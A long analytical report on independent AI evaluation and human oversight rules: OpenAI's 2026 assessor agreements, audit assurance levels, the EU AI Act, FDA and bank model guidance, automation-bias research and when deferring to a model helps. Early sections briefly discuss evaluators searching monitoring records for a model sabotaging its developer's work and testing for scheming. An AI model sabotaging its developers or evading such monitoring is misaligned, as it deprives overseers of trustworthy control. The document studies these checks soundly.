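In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from Nightingale researchers that OpenAI's access limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive result would still be useful if Apollo could explain exactly what had prevented a finding, but it would mislead readers who took it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

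### Access and evidence

Even generous access does not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how evaluators can produce useful results now that companies have promised to give them access. Suppose an evaluator searches a million monitoring records and finds no sign that a model sabotaged its developer's work. This is evidence of good behavior only if the search would probably have found sabotage. The evaluator can check this by first planting 100 known examples in the records. Finding no other sabotage is reassuring if the search catches 90 of them, but means very little if it catches 10. Even then, real sabotage might be harder to spot than the planted examples.

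The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard such searches can be. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

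Evaluators can therefore rely too much on machines as well. These investigators disclosed this weakness, so readers can treat their findings with suitable caution. But three people could not have checked all of the agents' output in six days.

### Who pays, and who may publish?

All the groups that signed agreements with OpenAI depend on it for access, and a developer that dislikes one group's findings can choose another for its next model. This can influence evaluators even if nobody threatens them or withholds payment, because they know they may want to be invited back.

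Payment could make this dependence worse. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that payment never depends on the results, and that some assessors decline it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models and credits for running them. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

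Goodfire's position is less clear because it reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Contract work can make models safer, but it gives the public less reason for confidence than a public report does.

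Restrictions on publishing have loosened in some respects. OpenAI's sample contract terms from 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing, and treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the sample terms did not limit its approval to those grounds.

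Under the 2026 agreements, Transluce has editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce and Apollo can both explain how any removals affected their conclusions.

Transluce and Apollo still can't publish everything they learn. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a serious problem that the public doesn't hear about. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can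 disclose the refusal.

OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they are published. This is one of the principles it released in September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Software companies ask for the same thing when someone finds a security flaw, because publishing too early can help attackers. But during the delay, people keep using the product without knowing about the problem. A fixed deadline would limit that risk better than an open-ended delay.

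Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they can come under political pressure. Press reports in 2026 described requests that CAISI staff report to a White House office. Such an arrangement could affect which models they examine and which results they release, especially when the government wants a domestic company to succeed or has quarreled with it. The arrangement would not by itself make their tests less accurate.

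### A proposal for audits

In January 2026, ten months before OpenAI's agreements, a large group of researchers proposed more formal rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Outside auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with published standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its management and its internal use of models, because testing one model can't reveal weaknesses in how the company makes decisions.

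The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can conclude from an audit. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider it the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more internal information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.

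AAL-3 and AAL-4 require progressively stronger evidence. At AAL-4, auditors check continuously and can rule out any significant deception by the company. For example, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept the company's list of where it uses a model, while an auditor at AAL-4 would need a way to discover uses missing from that list. Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

By this standard, OpenAI's agreements go beyond AAL-1 in the access they give assessors to internal records. They probably fall short of AAL-2 overall, because each covers only part of the company's work and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

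Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for organizations that could do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They understand the practical difficulties better than most, but they would also benefit from demand for audits. They warn in the proposal that audits could become a box-ticking exercise unless the standards are good, and that there are too few qualified auditors.

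### Does anyone test for over-reliance?

Most of this work concerns what a model can do or might try to do. Over-reliance depends on how users treat its answers, and system cards only partly address it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, has a section on over-reliance, which warns that people may stop noticing a model's mistakes as they come to trust it, and that a cautious tone might increase that trust. But it gives no figure for how often users accept wrong answers.

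In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests, to check whether a model's replies encourage an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. This is a different problem from users treating its outputs as oracles, because someone with no attachment to a chatbot can still copy a wrong drug dose from it.

The August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card describes tests for disallowed content and mental health, and adds tests of how the model treats users under 18. OpenAI ran its safety tests on the settings with the least reasoning, which account for most use, and its tests of dangerous abilities on the settings with the most. This is sensible, since scores from the strongest setting would be a poor guide to the answers most users get. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports tests of sycophancy.

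All these tests measure what the model writes, not how users respond to it. OpenAI has also asked biology experts to try its models and judge how far the answers would help a novice. This involves people, but the concern is that the model could help a malicious user succeed. It doesn't address over-reliance, where a well-meaning user might fail because of the model.

None of the four tasks in OpenAI's November agreements involves measuring how users respond to wrong answers. The auditing proposal could more easily cover this, since its list of risks includes errors that harm the user and social effects such as addiction to AI. The most direct evidence of how users respond has so far come from university researchers such as Bean and Qazi, who tested models that were already public.

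A trial with planted errors needs only black-box access to the model, which is less than a test for scheming needs. Getting permission before release would be harder, because a developer that worries about leaks from six evaluators is unlikely to show an unreleased model to the hundreds of people the trial needs. Developers could avoid the secrecy problem by running the trial during a limited release, after announcing the model but before millions of people use it.

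## What do laws and standards require?

None of the rules in this section requires a developer to run a trial with planted errors before release. They differ mainly in whether someone independent must check a model before use and whether anyone must address over-reliance.

| Rules | Independent check before use | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required for some biometric systems and many regulated products, while most other developers assess themselves | Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias |
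| US rules on medical software | The FDA reviews the evidence for many devices but not for exempt software | Part of the test for which software is exempt |
| US guidance to banks | Recommended, usually by the bank's own staff, but not for generative AI | Covered indirectly, as misuse of a model |
| US measures on frontier models | Voluntary, or not required | Not covered |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Whether a system falls under the list depends on the use its developer intends, so a general-purpose chatbot is usually outside it, even when someone asks it about chest pain.

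These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency termed automation bias in the article. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organization that uses it, or both.

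*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people supervise a system less well as it becomes more accurate, because they come to trust it. It also argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The article's current text does acknowledge over-reliance, but the post is right that it doesn't seriously address it, because knowing about over-reliance may not change what people do. The students in Skitka's study knew that the monitoring aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

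Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts most of the responsibility for awareness of automation bias on the developer, although the bias also depends on workload, training and time pressure, which the organization using the system controls. A developer can design a clear warning for a benefits system, but it can't stop an agency from giving each caseworker 200 decisions a day. The Act requires organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't limit their caseload.

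Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The wrongful arrests in the United States show why the exception for policing is worrying. They also show a limit of the rule, since a second person who compares the same two pictures adds little independent evidence.

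### Which systems can developers assess themselves?

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. In an assessment by "internal control", the developer checks its own quality procedures and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale, though authorities can investigate later.

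Developers assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control, for nearly all the listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers of biometric systems can do this only if they fully apply either harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognizes as a way to meet its laws) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organization that a national government has approved for this work.

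AI in a regulated product goes through the existing assessment procedure for that product. European law already requires an outside organization, called a notified body, to check most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. Software that ranks a hospital's job applicants usually doesn't get an outside check.

A developer can also conclude that a system for a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task for a human decision. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Automation bias makes it risky to assume that a preparatory task has little influence on the decision. If caseworkers read only a program's summaries of benefit applications, those summaries may determine many of the outcomes.

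### Medical software in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Exempt software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals.
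2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

For example, a program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could be exempt, but a program that reads X-rays or an app that gives patients a diagnosis could not. For many devices that aren't exempt, the FDA reviews the developer's evidence before sale. Like peer reviewers, its staff usually judge the test results the developer submits and don't run the model themselves.

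The fourth condition requires that doctors be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but not that they actually do so. The physicians in Qazi's trial were free to question GPT-4o's advice, and many were still misled. So the software that the FDA doesn't review is the software that depends most on doctors' checks to be safe.

In 2022, FDA guidance treated automation bias as a reason to regulate. The agency noted that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer than on software that gives a list of options, and that urgency makes over-reliance worse. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or that addressed a time-critical decision, therefore did not count as merely supporting a professional under the third condition. Regulated products included alarms that warn clinicians of sepsis.

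The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, then replaced that revision on January 29 with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Like its predecessors, the current version is not binding.

Lawyers' accounts of the revision seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the FDA moved its concerns about automation bias and urgency from the third condition to the fourth. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed both from its discussion of whether software supports a professional. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions and still warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on recommendations. Urgency would fit under the fourth condition because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

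The clearest practical change is that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends one diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The policy applies when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable in that adding bad options to a list doesn't help anyone. But the developer will often be the one to decide that only one option is appropriate, and the doctor then sees the kind of output that the FDA linked to automation bias in 2022.

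Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. That seems right for the guidance as a whole, though the FDA has become somewhat more permissive about over-reliance.

### Banks and "effective challenge"

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their potential losses. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, so it is weaker if their bonuses depend on approving the model or if managers can ignore them.

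Under SR 11-7, the people who validate a model should generally not build or use it, and should have no stake in the result. If developers do some of the validation, an independent person should review their work. Validation also covers models that a bank buys, and it continues after a model goes into use, with a review of each model at least once a year. Validators are usually bank employees, so this is not independent evaluation as defined earlier, but they can see data and code that an outsider might not.

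SR 11-7 also treated misuse as a source of risk. Even an accurate model can cause losses if people misunderstand its limits, and banks could respond by giving its output less weight or using it only alongside other models. This guidance came close to a rule against treating a model as an oracle, though it didn't call for banks to measure how often staff accept wrong outputs.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still calls for validation before first use in most cases. But it drops the annual review, leaves more of the timing and organization to each bank, and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care.

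Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. For that reason, software like Horizon would probably not count as a model, even though it can do great harm.

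The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC issued its own framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to use it to assess themselves.

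Under the OCC's framework, risk depends more on what a system is allowed to do than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can move customers' money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts internal memos. Reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action, and a bank can undermine their oversight by giving them too many approvals. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that one round of validation may not be enough for a system that can give different answers to the same question or change when a vendor updates it.

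The OCC's point about workload is more useful than a general instruction to be aware of automation bias, because an examiner can check it. If one person at a bank approves 1,000 fraud decisions in an eight-hour day, they have less than 29 seconds for each. But an examiner can only raise this as a concern, since the framework sets no limit.

### Rules for frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing or approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary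 review of new models* (2026) links the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit security flaws in software.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests that the National Security Agency will administer. Secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but the public won't be able to judge how demanding the tests are. A model could also pass them all and still give dangerous medical advice.

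In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as an agreement to self-police. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not require an independent test before release. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the Act itself lets developers do this without an outside evaluator.

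These measures mainly address catastrophes and attacks. A chatbot that persuades thousands of people to ignore a symptom could do serious harm without triggering any of these measures, because each case would look like an individual's bad decision.

### What do technical standards add?

Standards can turn a general legal duty into steps a developer can carry out and an auditor can check. The EU's harmonised standards also have legal effect, because authorities presume that a developer who follows them meets the requirements they cover. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would make the awareness duty more concrete and let it change with the evidence.

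The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organization should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An outside auditor can certify that an organization meets the standard, but the certificate covers the organization's management of AI, not the accuracy of any particular model.

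In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that independent assessors, or employees who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks. Companies do not have to follow either document unless a contract or law requires it.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

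*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that such policies can do more harm than good. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that human oversight rules legitimize flawed algorithms without fixing them. He cites evidence that people follow wrong advice from algorithms, override correct advice, and often can't tell the two apart, so a rule that depends on their judgment gives little protection. The rule also makes an algorithm look safe, which lets an agency adopt one that would be unacceptable if it acted alone. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

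The insurance industry provides an example of oversight in name only. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that software at the American insurer flagged claims for rejection and doctors signed off on them in batches. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the doctors spent too little time on each claim for training in automation bias to have helped.

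In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, similarly warns that many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once a person is watching it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people catch some errors that an algorithm acting alone would let through. A person can also hear an appeal, or notice something no designer expected, such as a benefits claim from someone listed as dead. Article 14 doesn't excuse a bad model, since the AI Act separately requires developers to test high-risk systems and make them suitably accurate. On this view, an agency that uses oversight to justify a faulty algorithm is breaking the rules, and the remedy is better enforcement.

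EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever decision the score implies.

This reply works only if the people doing the oversight catch more errors than they add. Dratsch's mammography experiment gives a rough idea of how small the difference can be. After an initial run of correct suggestions, the suggestions were right for 28 of the remaining 40 images. At the reported accuracy rates, the most experienced radiologists would get about 28.5 of those 40 right after seeing the suggestions, slightly better than the suggestions alone, and the least experienced would get about 24.7,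 which is worse than no review. The experimenters planted an unusually large number of errors, and with a more accurate program even the most experienced radiologists would have added more mistakes than they removed.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This is compatible with the best argument for oversight, which is that people catch errors, because those who believe it should be willing to provide evidence.

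A regulator could ask for that evidence as a test with planted errors. The people who will do the job would review cases at their normal pace and workload, and the organization would report how many wrong outputs they caught and how many correct ones they overturned. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. Planting one error in every 20 cases would require 2,000 cases, which a bank or benefits agency could spread across its staff. Someone without a stake in the result should run the test, as SR 11-7 recommended for validating the model itself.

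After release, the regulator could require records of how long each review took and how often reviewers overrode the model. These records can reveal reviews that take 1.2 seconds, but not whether a low override rate is a problem. Reviewers who accept 98% of outputs may be careless, or the model may be right 98% of the time. To find out, a second group could decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the model's output, and the organization could investigate the disagreements. If reviewers catch almost no errors, the regulator should stop counting them as a safeguard and judge whether the model is accurate enough to use without them.

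## When is it right to defer to a well-tested model?

If reviewers add more errors than they remove, a hospital or agency would do better to follow the model without checking each answer. To find out whether they do, it needs to know how often the model is wrong and how its reviewers respond to both wrong and right answers.

### When does review help?

Let *p* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the user wrongly overrides. Then:

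final error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

The first term covers the model's errors that the user doesn't catch, and the second covers the model's correct answers that the user wrongly overrides. The invented figures below compare two models over 1,000 cases.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (*p*) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught (*c*) | 60% | 20% |
| Share of right answers overridden (*o*) | 2% | 0.5% |
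| Errors the model makes | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that get past the user | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers the user spoils | 18 | about 5 |
| Wrong final decisions | 58 | about 45 |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but the user catches a smaller share of them, so at least as many go uncorrected. Final decisions improve only because the user changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Review used to prevent 42 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases (100 minus 58). It now prevents about 5, though the hospital still has to pay someone to look at all 1,000.

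Without review, the final error rate would simply be *p*. Review therefore helps only if *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*o* is less than *p*, which simplifies to:

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*o*

In other words, users have to correct more errors than they add. This gets harder as a model improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 9 times the override rate. At 5% it must be more than 19 times the override rate, and at 1% more than 99 times. If users of the newer model had kept overriding 2% of its right answers, they would have corrected 10 errors and spoiled 19 right answers, so they would have done better to follow the model every time.

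### Do people check less as models improve?

The example assumes that users catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. Experiments on visual search give some reason to expect this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

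In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked participants in a flight simulation to catch an automated system's failures while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer failures if the system's reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they did well either way. The experiment shows that people relax when automation is predictable and they are busy, which is slightly different from relaxing because it is accurate.

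Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As machines took over more of a task, people did better in normal operation and worse when the machine failed. The losses were greatest when the machine selected actions as well as analyzing information. The study compared how much machines did, not how often they were right. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, applies the older automation research to medicine and warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI models rarely make errors. That seems likely, but nobody can calculate from these studies how far the share of errors clinicians catch will fall when a particular model improves.

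Evidence that a model has passed a test may have a similar effect. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it. That survey measured attitudes, but Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance in their aircraft experiment and found that people switched answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested.

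A label can do good or harm. Suppose a label on the older model in the table reduced the catch rate from 60% to 50%, so that ten more errors got through in every 1,000 cases. The label would make up for those errors if it also reduced the override rate from 2% to below about 0.9%. It could easily make up for the extra errors on a very accurate model, but probably not on a mediocre one.

### The case for following the model

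Someone whose model is more accurate than they are can improve their results by always following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, the person should then be involved at all. On average, a person and a model together don't outperform the better of the two alone, so involving the person doesn't generally improve on the model's results.

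Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by about 0.23.

People working with the AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

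In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they rejected four more of its right answers than of its wrong ones. When they classified pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

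Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This counts against the idea that a little more information will make reviewers useful.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have involved modern language models. Their results also varied greatly, and comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two assumes that someone knows in advance whether the human or the AI is better. But newer medical studies had similar findings. In a randomized trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, their AI model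 beat 78% of the radiologists on one measure of accuracy, but giving radiologists its output did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave the output too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who steps in to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They think AI could be ready to work without supervision in some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. They compare medicine with chess, where a computer first beat the world champion in 1997 and computers alone had overtaken teams of people and computers by 2017.

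Requiring a human reviewer can also harm people if the model makes fewer mistakes alone. Suppose a model alone would misdiagnose 50 patients in 1,000 and a doctor using it would misdiagnose 70. A rule that requires the doctor's approval would then lead to 20 more misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but their preference isn't evidence that doctors make fewer mistakes.

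### Is the model really better?

The argument depends on showing that the model is more accurate in practice, and much of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies that the essay cites. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, Google's system took better medical histories than physicians, but the patients were simulated. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

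Sumant Ranji, a doctor who replied to the essay, objects that doing better on measurable steps of care doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomized trial of a language model in Kenyan primary care clinics. The model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Yet in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, language models scored 4.25 to 4.72 for following medical guidelines on written cases, compared with an average of 2.86 for Kenyan clinicians.

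Emanuel could fairly reply that the Kenyan trial tested clinicians using a model, which is the combination he expects to disappoint. But that leaves his own claim untested. Settling the question would require a trial that assigns some patients to the model alone, which law and medical ethics make difficult. The comparison with chess doesn't help much either, because a chess program has complete information about the board and the result is clear when the game ends, while a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

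Tests of "the model alone" usually give the model a complete description of the case, which participants in Bean's trial often failed to do. A hospital that removed the doctor would also lose the questions the doctor asks, such as whether the patient has a stiff neck, unless the model could be relied on to ask them.

### What an average error rate leaves out

Even an accurate *p* can mislead, because the formula gives all errors equal weight. Suppose that missing one of the model's errors does 20 times as much harm as overriding one of its right answers, perhaps because the first means an untreated infection and the second an unnecessary blood test. The condition for review to help becomes 20*pc* > (1 − *p*)*o*. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, review then reduces harm as long as the catch rate is more than 95% of the override rate, instead of more than 19 times the override rate, and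 even a fairly poor reviewer could manage that. If overriding a right answer does more harm than missing an error, as when a doctor withholds a drug that the patient needs, the catch rate must be even higher than 19 times the override rate.

A model's errors also tend to be correlated. Two doctors who each make a mistake in 1% of cases will usually make different mistakes, so one may catch the other's. A model with the same error rate may make nearly all its mistakes in patients with one drug interaction, and make them in every hospital that uses it. A second opinion from the same model would not help these patients. But once someone discovers the fault, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than retraining thousands of doctors. It is therefore safer to defer to a model when someone is looking for patterns in its errors and when errors are discovered quickly.

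A model can also have a low overall error rate and still be unreliable on cases unlike those in its test set. Imagine that 950 of 1,000 patients resemble those in the test, and the model is wrong about 1% of them. The other 50 have a condition it has rarely encountered, and it is wrong about 40% of those. It makes about 30 errors in total, or 3%, but anyone who defers to it because of that low rate will be wrong about 20 of the 50 unusual patients. A doctor who can recognize these patients might do better with them. According to Medical Economics, the essay by Emanuel and colleagues mentions studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

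### Does using a model erode the skill to check it?

Doctors who rely on a model may also lose the ability to catch its errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centers that had introduced software to detect polyps, growths in the bowel. Whether doctors used the software depended on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the software was introduced.

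Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

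The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else could have changed over those months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

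| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement, and only while they used the software. They did not clearly keep the benefit afterwards, but neither group became worse than before.

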